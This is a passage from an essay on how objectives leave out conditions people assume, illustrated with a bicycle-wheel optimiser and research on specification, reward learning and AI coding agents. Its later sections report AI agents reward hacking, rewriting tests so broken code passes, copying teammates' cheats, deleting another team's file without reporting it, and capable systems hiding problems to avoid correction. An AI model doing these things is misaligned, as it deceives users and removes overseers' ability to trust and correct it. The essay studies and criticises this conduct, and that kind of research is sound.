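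McCarthy's answer was to stop listing. The rule becomes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. He called this assumption circumscription. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the crossing", and let A(P) be everything the program knows about P. The program may then try out any property Φ in place of P:

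if A(Φ) is true, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P also has Φ

Suppose the program is given only the fact that a leak prevents the crossing, and let Φ(x) mean "x is the leak". That fact stays true with Φ in place of P, and the leak does have P, so the program infers that the leak is the only obstacle. If it is given no obstacle, it can choose a Φ that is true of nothing and infer that nothing prevents the crossing. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this kind of reasoning, because in it a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. In the first case, adding the fact that the oars are missing means the program can no longer infer that the leak is the only obstacle.

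The same assumption is in effect built into the rider's optimiser, which accepts any wheel her specification doesn't rule out. The assumption is sensible for boats, because they are built to cross water and most boats on a riverbank float. It is much less sensible for a wheel produced by a search that has just removed whatever the specification didn't require.

In a section called *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy imagines giving someone an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. The puzzle mentions no bridge, but he argues that its wording doesn't rule one out. He then proposes a helicopter, a winged horse, and having the others hang on to the outside of the boat. When he hears the intended solution,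 he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

In McCarthy's river-crossing puzzle, a solver suggests using a bridge that the puzzle doesn't mention. When bridges are excluded, he suggests a helicopter. McCarthy calls him an "inventive dunce", and he behaves much like an optimiser. McCarthy notes that puzzles come with a convention that nothing exists beyond what the text and common knowledge imply. On a real riverbank, that assumption is only a guess. The rider's program applies the puzzle convention to her request, but she uses the wheel on a real road, where conditions she didn't mention can matter.

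McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal picture before they have thought of sea monsters at all, so giving sea monsters a very low probability instead of ruling them out doesn't avoid the problem. Likewise, a designer can't assign a probability to a condition she has never thought of.

The website Meaningness suggests a more relaxed approach, which is to cross the river when you come to it. From the bank you can see whether you can use the boat, along with problems you couldn't reasonably have anticipated. The site acknowledges that this approach can leave you stuck, and that planning ahead is especially valuable when such mistakes are likely or serious. Waiting would work well for a wheel that doesn't fit the rider's fork, since she would find out in her garage, but it could be dangerous with a cracked spoke, which she might discover only on a fast descent.

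### Good fit as the absence of misfits

In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), the architect Christopher Alexander gave another reason why the list of conditions has no natural end. Essence of Software's *What is a design problem?* explains that, in his framework, a designer shapes a form to fit a context. The context for a cork is the wine bottle, but a designer who widens it to include the cellar also has to worry about the cork drying out or rotting.

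In a few cases the designer can describe the context completely. To make a metal plate flat, an engineer inks a standard flat block, rubs the plate against it and grinds down the spots that pick up ink. The word "flat", with a tolerance, covers every condition the plate must meet to fit the block. No such description exists for a house. Hardly anyone could define a house that fits its occupants, but anyone can point to a kitchen that is hard to clean or a place where rain comes in. Alexander called such faults misfits and argued that people recognise good fit only as the absence of misfits.

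Alexander represented a design's condition as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each possible misfit. A one means that the misfit occurs, so the designer wants all zeros. The rider's request covers only the digit for "collapses under 100 kg" and leaves out the digits for folding in corners, rusting by spring and rubbing on the fork. Because the list of possible misfits is endless, Alexander advised designers to write down the ones most likely to cause trouble, and thought nobody could do better.

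Essence of Software gives a modern example. On the iPhone X, the gap beside the mute switch trapped some users' hair and pulled it out when they moved the phone away from their heads. Probably no one would think to put "must not pull hair out" in the requirements for a switch. The only fully reliable way to find a misfit is to try the design in its real context, but by then it may have done damage. Testing a prototype is safer, but the test conditions can differ enough from real use to hide a rare disaster. According to the essay, designers identify most misfits from experience. For example, computers have a trash folder because people kept deleting files by accident.

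Philip Steadman finds Alexander's method paradoxical because Alexander wanted designers to work out the misfits before they had any preconception of the form, but a designer needs a reasonably clear idea of the form to imagine a misfit. Nobody who has seen only ordinary wheels worries about spokes that all lie in one plane, so the rider would probably think of that misfit only after the program had produced the flat wheel. A list written before the search mostly covers the failures of wheels that its author already knows.

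### What wheel standards test

Even so, people do write finite lists, and cyclists trust their lives to wheels that have passed them. The 2023 edition of ISO's wheel standard contains seven tests. ISO's *Cycles — Safety requirements for bicycles* (2014), the first edition, had only four:

| Test | What the tester does | In the 2014 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rotational accuracy | Turns the wheel once and measures how far the rim strays sideways and up or down | Yes |
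| Static strength | Pushes the rim sideways | Yes |
| Wheel retention | Pulls on the axle for one minute in the direction in which the wheel comes out | Yes |
| Greenhouse effect | Leaves a composite wheel in a hot chamber | Yes |
| Heat resistance | Heats a composite rim as a rim brake would | No |
| Impact | Strikes the rim | No |
| Overpressure | Inflates the tyre beyond its maximum pressure | No |

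The pull on the axle is 2,300 newtons, more than twice the rider's weight. Composite wheels have had a heat test since 2014, but it reproduces the heat inside a hot car or shed. A test for heat from braking followed in 2023.

ISO's foreword lists the three additions without explaining them. A catalogue summary of *EN ISO 4210-7:2023*, the European version published by CEN, says the new methods cover emerging wheel technologies, and the impact and overpressure tests address failures from impacts and faulty inflation. This suggests that the committee was responding to new materials and broken wheels, though the summary mentions no particular accident. CEN gave its members until July 2024, ten years after the first edition, to withdraw conflicting national standards. Another catalogue's entry for the ISO version already lists a further revision in development.

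Kerbs were as much a hazard in 2014 as in 2023, but a wheel could pass every test in the first edition without anyone striking it. Wheelmakers presumably knew about kerbs. The list could omit them because the people using it were designing wheels for customers who would ride over kerbs and complain if the wheels failed.

The list is also short because ISO limits it to safety and leaves the rules for public roads to national governments. Cycling's world federation, the UCI, has its own approval rules for racing wheels. The list doesn't cover price, comfort or looks, but riders can usually learn about those by reading reviews or trying the wheel. Seven tests may well be enough to supplement what wheelmakers and customers know.

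### Terms that nobody writes into a contract

Contracts, like objective functions, have gaps. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what each side must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody foresees everything and even the foreseeable cases take time to write down. In 2018 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared the reward functions of AI systems with incomplete contracts. They emphasised that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply the missing terms.

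Sales law covers the conditions of use with a few general phrases. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the basis of sales law in nearly every American state, a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer needs the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the goods must normally suit that purpose too. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 treats safety and durability as part of a product's quality. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 defines a safe product by the risks it presents under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use, including how long people actually use it.

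If the rider had bought her wheel from a shop and it rusted through in its first winter, she would have grounds for complaint under the implied term that goods be fit for "ordinary purposes", even though she had never mentioned salt. That phrase can cover conditions nobody thought of because a judge decides what it means afterwards, with a particular broken wheel as evidence. The rider's optimiser has to score thousands of wheels before any of them breaks, and there is no formula for "ordinary purposes" that she could add to the constraints. American sellers can also often exclude such implied terms by selling goods "as is", and asking only for minimum weight is close to asking for a wheel on those terms.

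The comparison with contracts has another limit. A wheelbuilder respects unwritten terms partly because she understands them and partly because she could lose customers or be sued if she ignored them. An ordinary optimiser can ignore a term that isn't in its score without lowering that score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed research into AI that could connect an incomplete contract with the surrounding law and custom, as people do. Language models are an obvious candidate for supplying the unwritten terms because they learn from vast amounts of human writing.

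### When the search is stronger than the list

Alexander noticed why short lists of requirements work. Someone matching a button looks for the right size, colour and number of holes. She doesn't add that it mustn't carry an electric charge of a thousand coulombs, although such a button would store more energy than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Her three requirements are enough because the button box contains only ordinary buttons. A program that searched through every physically describable button would need a longer list.

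ISO's static strength test similarly relies on the wheel being ordinary. On a rear wheel, the tester pushes the rim only away from the sprockets, which is the weaker direction on an ordinary wheel. An ordinary wheel that passes can probably withstand a push from the other side too, but an optimiser could exploit this test like any other one-sided load. The tester pushes once at a spoke and once between two spokes. Usefully, the instructions don't specify which spokes, so the optimiser can't simply reinforce the places that will be tested.

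A nearly complete list can still fail completely. Take the earlier wheel of 1,000 grams, but with 20 properties that each need their own metal, and let the value of each again be the square root of its grams. The optimiser divides the metal equally among the properties on the list and gives the others none. The table shows how much value the wheel loses compared with an even split among all 20:

| Properties on the list | Loss if the values add up | Loss if the wheel is only as good as its worst property |
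|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 100% |
| 10 | 29% | 100% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

If the values are added together, the rider can stop at 19 without losing much. People treat comfort and looks roughly this way, since a good ride can make up for an ugly rim. Strength in a corner is different, because no amount of rust resistance makes up for a wheel that folds. Finite lists should therefore work tolerably for qualities that people trade against each other. They are much riskier for conditions that can each destroy the product, and most of ISO's tests concern such conditions.

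*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* argues that adding conditions to an objective makes it harder to check, and that a single mistake is enough to give it a bad optimum. In its example, a powerful AI whose goal is to keep a glass full of water might score best by taking over everything that could ever disturb the glass. Limiting the AI's planning time might only lead it to copy its own code without the limit.

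These cases are imagined, and readers of the essay objected that reaching the maximum of a function is often difficult. The author accepted this and restated the danger as an overlap between bad outcomes that score highly and strategies that the AI can actually carry out. The danger then depends heavily on what the optimiser can change. If the rider's program can vary only the number of spokes, their thickness and the width of the hub, a good engineer could probably think of most of the ways the resulting wheels might fail. If the program can put any material in any shape, she has to foresee the failures of wheels that nobody has ever built, so the list of conditions must be much longer even though the rider wants the same wheel.

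### Conditions that concern people

Wheel standards mostly represent people as numbers. ISO's sideways push stands in for a rider leaning or swerving, and the 640 newtons in its fatigue test is the weight of about 65 kg. A program can optimise a wheel against these numbers without any information about cyclists, because the committee already took cyclists into account when it set them.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give reasons to want more AI systems that contain no model of human beings. They imagine an AI system that has designed a mass transit network for a new city. Its operators test it on invented cities, and the plans look reasonable and come with good arguments. If the system has no model of human beings, this is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good. If it has learned what people approve of, the plans may look good because it optimised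 them for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. They also worry that an accurate model of people makes it easier to manipulate them, and that programming errors could do more harm in a system that contains such a model.

Yet Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the transit system is a hard example for their proposal. A transit system exists for people to use, so it is difficult to specify one without modelling people at all. A network designed without considering how far passengers are willing to walk could be very fast but have few passengers. They add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Similarly, someone who had never seen a bicycle could learn from ISO's tests roughly how heavy riders are, that they sometimes hit things, and that they leave their wheels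 in hot places.

Rohin Shah of DeepMind discussed this with Garrabrant in February 2021. He agreed that a system that models people is uncomfortably close to one that manipulates them, but argued that any AI system needs some information about human preferences to do something people like. He preferred to think of a scale from 0 to 10, on which a system's position depends mainly on its task and less on who trains it or how. A physics system would be low on the scale, and a marketing system would be high.

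Garrabrant replied that the training matters too, because when people judge how a system reached its answers as well as the answers, their judgements carry a lot of information about the people making them. Shah largely accepted this for physics, where he guessed that such feedback might multiply a system's information about humans by ten, a number he said he had made up. In sales or marketing, he guessed it would add only about 1%. Garrabrant still wanted researchers to explore whether AI could do advanced science without modelling people, but Shah expected that learning general reasoning from humans would usually be so much easier that this approach would prevail.

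Shah's basic point is hard to dispute for a bicycle wheel, since the 100 kg in the rider's request is already a fact about a person. It is still unclear how many such facts can be turned into numbers in advance. Engineers can put a number on how strong the wheel must be in a corner, but the American rule that an ordinary adult must be able to assemble the bicycle contains no number. They can check it only if they have some idea of what such an adult finds confusing.

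### A danger nobody asked about

A product can also do everything its user wants and still cause a disaster. In John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The generator works as promised, and its owner puts the plans online. Nobody asked the model whether the design could easily be turned into a weapon. Its answer would have been yes, but nothing prompted it to raise the subject, and now nobody can withdraw the plans. More tests of cost, output or reliability would not have revealed the problem.

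Wentworth argues that users can't be expected to ask the right questions, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to understand, and people are least likely to see the dangers in those problems. It is better for designers to deal with a danger once than for every user to remember it every time. Some table saws, for example, stop when the blade touches skin. If users overlook a serious danger once in every thousand uses, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after 5,000 uses is below 1%.

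A reader objected that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, and could keep falling towards zero. If they fall fast enough, the expected total number of disasters stays small. For example, if the expected number is 0.1 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total for all time is 0.2. At a constant 0.1 a year, there would be about one disaster every decade. But people have usually learned from accidents that left them able to change the design and try again. In Wentworth's example, they can't take the design back.

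Another reader saw the scenario as a story about dangerous technology spreading rather than about a misaligned AI. That seems right, since even an AI that did exactly what its user wanted could have produced the generator. But the specification was still incomplete, because most people who wanted cheap electricity would have agreed at once to a condition about weapons if someone had suggested it.

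A model that imitates human writers could fail to inherit their caution, as one reader explained. Suppose that 99% of the people capable of inventing such a generator would notice the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% would miss it and publish. Every article explaining how to build one would then come from the careless 1%, and a model that continued such an article in the style of its likely author would be imitating them.

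Another suggestion was that an AI system should help only when it has good reason to believe that the user understands the consequences and still wants to go ahead. In the fusion case, it would discuss the effects on society before providing any plans. The user would then not need to think of asking about those effects, provided the system identified them.

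## Do AI systems that understand ordinary language supply the unstated conditions?

An AI system can only warn its user about a fusion generator's dangers if it identifies them without being asked. The rider would rely on the same ability if she asked a language model for a wheel instead of using an optimiser. A current language model doesn't need to be told that bicycles get rained on, and it will answer yes if she asks whether a commuter's wheel will meet road salt in winter. But it might leave out stainless spokes if she asks only for a light wheel. Its training may also have rewarded something easier to measure than how long a wheel lasts.

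A shop assistant on commission can know that a wheel will rust and not tell the customer. So it helps to ask separately whether an AI system has information about rain, whether it uses that information without being asked, and whether its training rewards it for doing so.

### A judge that recognises bad wheels

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made one part of AI alignment easier than some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected. Members of this nonprofit had long warned that human values are too complicated to write down as a function that scores outcomes. Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to being such a function. Someone can describe an outcome to it in ordinary words, ask how good it is, and usually get a sensible answer.

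The rider's program could describe each wheel to a language model and discard those the model classifies as unfit for commuting. The model's role would then be somewhat like that of the judge in a sales dispute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that the institute had never doubted that a very capable AI could predict what people value. He thinks the hard part is getting an AI to pursue those things. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett accepted the distinction between predicting values and pursuing them, but argued that people now have a usable description of what they value, which they once seemed to lack.

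A language model that usually judges wheels correctly can still fail when a program searches for its mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly approves one bad wheel in a thousand. If the rider shows it five bad wheels from a shop, the chance that it approves any of them is about 0.5%. If her program shows it 100,000 bad wheels, it will approve about 100, and if any of those is lighter than every sound wheel, the program will return a bad wheel.

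### Does the score have to describe what we want?

Alex Turner objects to the assumption that developers need a score that captures everything they want. In two essays from 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target* and *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping a system and doesn't have to describe the finished one. The loss determines how the system's internal numbers change at each step of training, and what matters is the behaviour that builds up from those changes.

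In the first stage of a language model's training, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss has no term for rust, but a model that has learned something about rust can more easily predict text about old bicycles.

The wheel example is misleading when applied to AI training. Its optimiser selects a wheel directly by its score, so nothing protects a property that isn't scored. Developers who train an AI system produce a designer, which might then make wheels with good properties that nobody scored. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that the robot eventually maximises its proxy, but training on a proxy doesn't necessarily produce such a robot.

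Turner's objection is a good one, but if the score doesn't determine what the system ends up pursuing, even an excellent score can't guarantee the result, and developers need another way to predict what their training will produce. Systems can also learn habits from gaps in a reward, as did the program that learned to ride its simulated bicycle in circles.

### Taking the reward from the real world

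Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI systems to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they suggest that a health assistant could earn reward from signals such as its user's heart rate and sleep, with the user's feedback helping to decide which signals count. Similarly, wheel designs could be scored by how well they last on real commuters' bicycles. The scores would then reflect the effects of rain, kerbs and clumsy fitting without anyone having to list these conditions.

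Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that rewards of this kind are still proxies, and that a sufficiently capable system would find unwanted ways to raise them, such as manipulating the people who give feedback. A wheel program could go wrong in a similar but smaller way. If it is scored on how few breakages riders report in a year, it could do very well with a wheel so awkward to fit that nobody rides on it.

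Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and adjust the reward before they become serious. Byrnes replies that a capable system would have a reason to prevent the adjustment, for instance by hiding whatever might cause concern. His objection applies only to systems that can foresee being corrected. An ordinary wheel optimiser can't, so scoring its wheels on real roads would be an improvement, though some riders would fall while testing bad designs.

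Byrnes leaves open the possibility that rewards can produce good behaviour. He thinks human kindness comes partly from rewards built into the brain, but nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would do the same for an AI system.

### Language models as bicycle designers

*Bike-Bench* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different kinds of software design whole bicycles. Each design is a list of 70 numbers and settings, which the benchmark scores on ten objectives, including weight, stiffness, air drag and the rider's joint angles. For another of these objectives, the researchers collected 10,350 yes-or-no answers to the question "Does this bicycle look easy to use?" and trained a model to predict the share of people who would say yes.

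A design must also meet 15 constraints. Most are geometric, and two require a safety factor of at least 1.5 under different loads. The only language model in the test was OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers showed it ten designs with their scores and asked for ten new ones, repeating this until they had 10,000 designs in each of two settings:

| Source of the designs | Designs that met all 15 constraints |
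|---|---|
| People using drawing software | About 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 0.28% and 0.63% |
| Three ordinary optimisers | 92% to 100% |

The people did badly mainly because, as *FRAMED* had found, few of them adjusted the tube thickness. The optimisers had a large advantage over o4-mini because they could score a design, change it and score it again, while o4-mini had only its ten examples.

*BikeBench*, by Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and colleagues, tested GPT-5 on a later version of the benchmark, which has 40 constraints. It set the model's reasoning to high and showed it 25 valid and 25 invalid designs. GPT-5's own designs broke an average of 0.45 constraints in the easier setting and 1.29 in the harder one, where the riders and their needs were new. The human designs broke an average of 2.7. Every failed design breaks at least one constraint, so at least 55% of GPT-5's designs in the easier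 setting met all 40.

That is far better than o4-mini's result, although the new version also lowered the required safety factor to 1 and gave the model more examples. An evolutionary algorithm still did better, with no violations. Both language models are more than a year old, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

Neither result shows whether a language model supplies unstated conditions, because the examples came with their scores. The later version has an optional setting that is closer to the rider's problem. It hides all but six of the 32 geometric constraints, and the software has to infer the hidden ones from existing designs. The six stay visible because at least 5% of the human designs break each of them, which would make the examples a poor guide. The main results don't use this setting, and neither version scores designs for rain or wear.

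In *Generative Optimization*, Regenwetter, Picard and colleagues (2024) propose a tool for customers like the rider. They imagine a bicycle maker whose customers describe what they want in words or send a photograph. An AI model turns this into precise requirements and adds any constraints the customers forgot, and an optimiser then looks for the best design. This division of labour seems sensible because optimisers reliably meet stated constraints but cannot add missing ones.

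The tool could find the missing constraints through inverse optimisation, which works backwards from existing designs to the requirements they appear to satisfy. If nearly every wheel on sale has spokes that lean outwards, the software can infer that a flat wheel is unacceptable without being given the reason. But it would also learn to repeat the mistakes in its examples. Software that learned from the human designs in *BikeBench*, 95% of which fail one of the two strength constraints, might infer that thin tubes are normal. The bicycle maker is hypothetical, and Regenwetter and colleagues report no test of the whole tool.

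### Code that passes its tests

Software provides more direct evidence, because reviewers can check both whether a piece of work passes its tests and whether it is fit to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average.

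One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The request described the function's inputs and behaviour but didn't mention documentation or the project's formatting rules. A regular contributor would know about these, and the agent could have found them because both projects are well documented.

The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it hadn't seen, in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its proposed changes by hand. None was ready for the project to accept, not even the four that had passed every test:

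| Problem | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests was fairly good evidence that the main function worked but, in this tiny sample, little evidence about anything else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task.

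Claude 3.7 Sonnet could certainly have explained why software needs documentation, so these omissions were probably not due to ignorance. METR suspects that training is part of the reason. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can score, and a computer can check whether a function returns the right answer much more easily than whether its documentation is good. The models may therefore have had more practice at the parts of the job that tests can measure. The study doesn't test this explanation, and METR notes that many projects have lower standards than these two.

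METR (2026) followed this up by having four maintainers, who decide what goes into real projects, review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers came from three projects, and the changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

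The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model whose changes won approval 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these changes had poor style, ignored the project's standards, broke other code, or didn't fix the problem.

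METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault in its earlier study, which favored the AI systems. But each model had a single attempt, which put it at a disadvantage, because a human developer would normally revise the work after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Most of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure.

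Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail. A wheel test that required 36 spokes would reject a sound wheel with 32. Such wrongful rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected change for only one of 27 issues.

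### How cheating differs from leaving something out

An agent that does the work it was asked to do but leaves out documentation that nobody mentioned has made an innocent omission. If it rewrites a test so that broken code passes, it is cheating, because it makes the work look finished when it isn't. The rider's program returned a flat wheel because nothing in her request counted against one. It would have been cheating if it had tampered with the scales. A better understanding of what people want should make omissions rarer, but it won't necessarily prevent cheating, since an agent that cheats may already know that the user would object.

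The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rates at the bottom of the list as well as the top:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
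|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Differences in knowledge probably account for little of this gap, since any of these models could presumably explain why a user wouldn't want a faked result. Differences in training seem a more likely cause, although the tracker can't show that.

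Even the lowest rate would matter to someone who relies heavily on an agent. At 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks is about 55%. The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower, because Gray Swan chose its scenarios to study cheating. The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate, also 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Faisal describes a case that is harder to classify. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't cross, as well as tampering with the scoring. But people also take for granted that an agent won't delete files their colleagues are using, just as they take for granted that a bicycle wheel will survive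 rain. Some of what the tracker counts as cheating may therefore be closer to the rider's problem, where the objective left out a condition that people assumed.

Models also cheat outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to Faisal, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

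Agents can pick up cheating from each other too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when they learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and had no earlier work from teammates to look at. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". George Sturt's wheelwrights learned unwritten conditions from the people around them, and these agents seem to have learned shortcuts in much the same way.

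### Doing more than the user asked

Users complain more often about overeagerness than about this kind of cheating, for which the usual technical term is reward hacking. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, mostly from public discussions among programmers. An AI model sorted the reports into categories, which can overlap, and labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking.

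These are unverified complaints, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They probably also undercount cheating, because a user who sees all the tests pass may never find out that the agent faked them. Users are much more likely to notice when an agent reorganises files nobody asked it to touch. The reports suggest that agents can either ignore a user's unstated conditions or go too far in guessing what the user wants. A rider who asks for a lighter wheel would welcome stainless spokes but might be annoyed to receive a redesigned bicycle.

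In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (July 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose measuring such misunderstandings by the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it actually did. They call this gap the genie coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality. They interpret the request as a reasonable person would. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't expect a bag of raw beans or a cup snatched from a stranger.

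They distinguish two kinds of genie. The Dionysus genie is named after the god who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. It takes the words literally and produces something the user never meant, such as a coffee plantation. The golem genie is named after a clay guardian in Jewish legend. It delivers what the user wanted but does damage along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's computers to book a seat on a full flight. If the rider asked for a light wheel, a Dionysus genie might give her a furniture caster. A golem would find her an excellent wheel but might pay for it with her neighbour's credit card.

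To test agents, Schneier and Raghavan would give them realistic tools inside a sealed copy of a real system, and tasks with a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would be impossible to complete honestly. The test would also repeat the same request in contexts that call for different actions. For example, a track racer and a commuter in a snowy city might both ask for a light wheel but need different ones.

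The scoring would focus on an agent's worst behaviour and give more weight to failures that do more harm. It would also have to reward completing tasks, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions. Schneier and Raghavan would repeat the tests with different limits on what the agent can do, because its freedom to act depends on both the model and the software around it.

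The coefficient is only a proposal, with no published scores yet. One reader of the essay objected that AI systems can, or soon will, recognise when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in a sealed copy weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Reasonable people also disagree about what a request means. METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already accepted, so even a careful human contributor would probably fall well short of a perfect score. A genie benchmark would need a similar human baseline to show how much of an agent's score comes from taking requests too literally and how much from ordinary disagreement.

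## Which methods narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

If a rider can't rely on an AI system to fill in what she left out of her request, she can change how her program uses the request. Robust optimisation, domain randomisation and wheel standards protect her against conditions that somebody has listed. Other methods offer some protection against conditions that nobody listed, but they usually make the wheel heavier or take more work.

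### Treating the request as evidence

The rider's program treats her score as a complete account of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written score as evidence about what its author wants, and interpreting it in light of the situations she had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. Her test maps contain no lava, and her reward doesn't mention it. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her choice is no evidence that she is indifferent to lava. The robot should treat both rewards as equally likely to reflect what she wants.

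Let w be a list of weights that gives the true importance of each feature, and let w̃ be the list that the designer wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the situations she had in mind. The probability that w is what she really wants is then:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was before she wrote anything. The product w·φ̃ is how good the resulting behaviour would be if w were true, and β is larger for a designer who is better at writing scores. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every score she could have written, so w becomes more likely only if her actual score produces better behaviour, judged by w, than the alternatives would have.

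Suppose the true score for a wheel is the grams saved plus a weight times x, where x is the change in sideways stiffness compared with an ordinary wheel. A flat wheel has x of about −1, and a wheel twice as stiff as usual has x of 1. The rider was thinking of ordinary wheels, for which x is zero. The weight on stiffness therefore makes no difference to w·φ̃ or Z(w), and her request tells the program nothing about it. If the program starts out thinking that −50, 0 and 50 are equally likely, it still thinks so afterwards:

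| Wheel | Score if the weight is −50 | If it is 0 | If it is 50 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat, 6 g lighter | 56 | 6 | −44 | −44 |
| Twice as stiff, 6 g lighter | −44 | 6 | 56 | −44 |

If the program averaged the three scores, it would still choose the flat wheel over the ordinary one, by 6 to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the plan with the best worst case, so it keeps the ordinary wheel.

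The program also rejects the stiffer wheel, which the rider would have loved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Given the information that no rider minds extra stiffness, the program could rule out the weight of −50 and accept the stiffer wheel. It could also query the rider, which the researchers expect to be the most important remedy.

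"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method reliably avoided the lava when their sensors had a separate signal for each type of ground. They also mostly avoided it when each square gave them only 50 noisy numbers and nobody had built a lava detector. They did worse when software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, and Alice, the designer, wrote a reward that used only those labels. The method then had to find a score on the raw numbers that would reproduce behaviour based on the labels, and also work out how uncertain that score was.

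The method needs a lot of computing, since the program has to work out what behaviour each candidate score would produce. The true score, or something close to it, must be among the candidates. If the numbers that describe a wheel leave out the type of metal, none of the candidate scores can account for rust.

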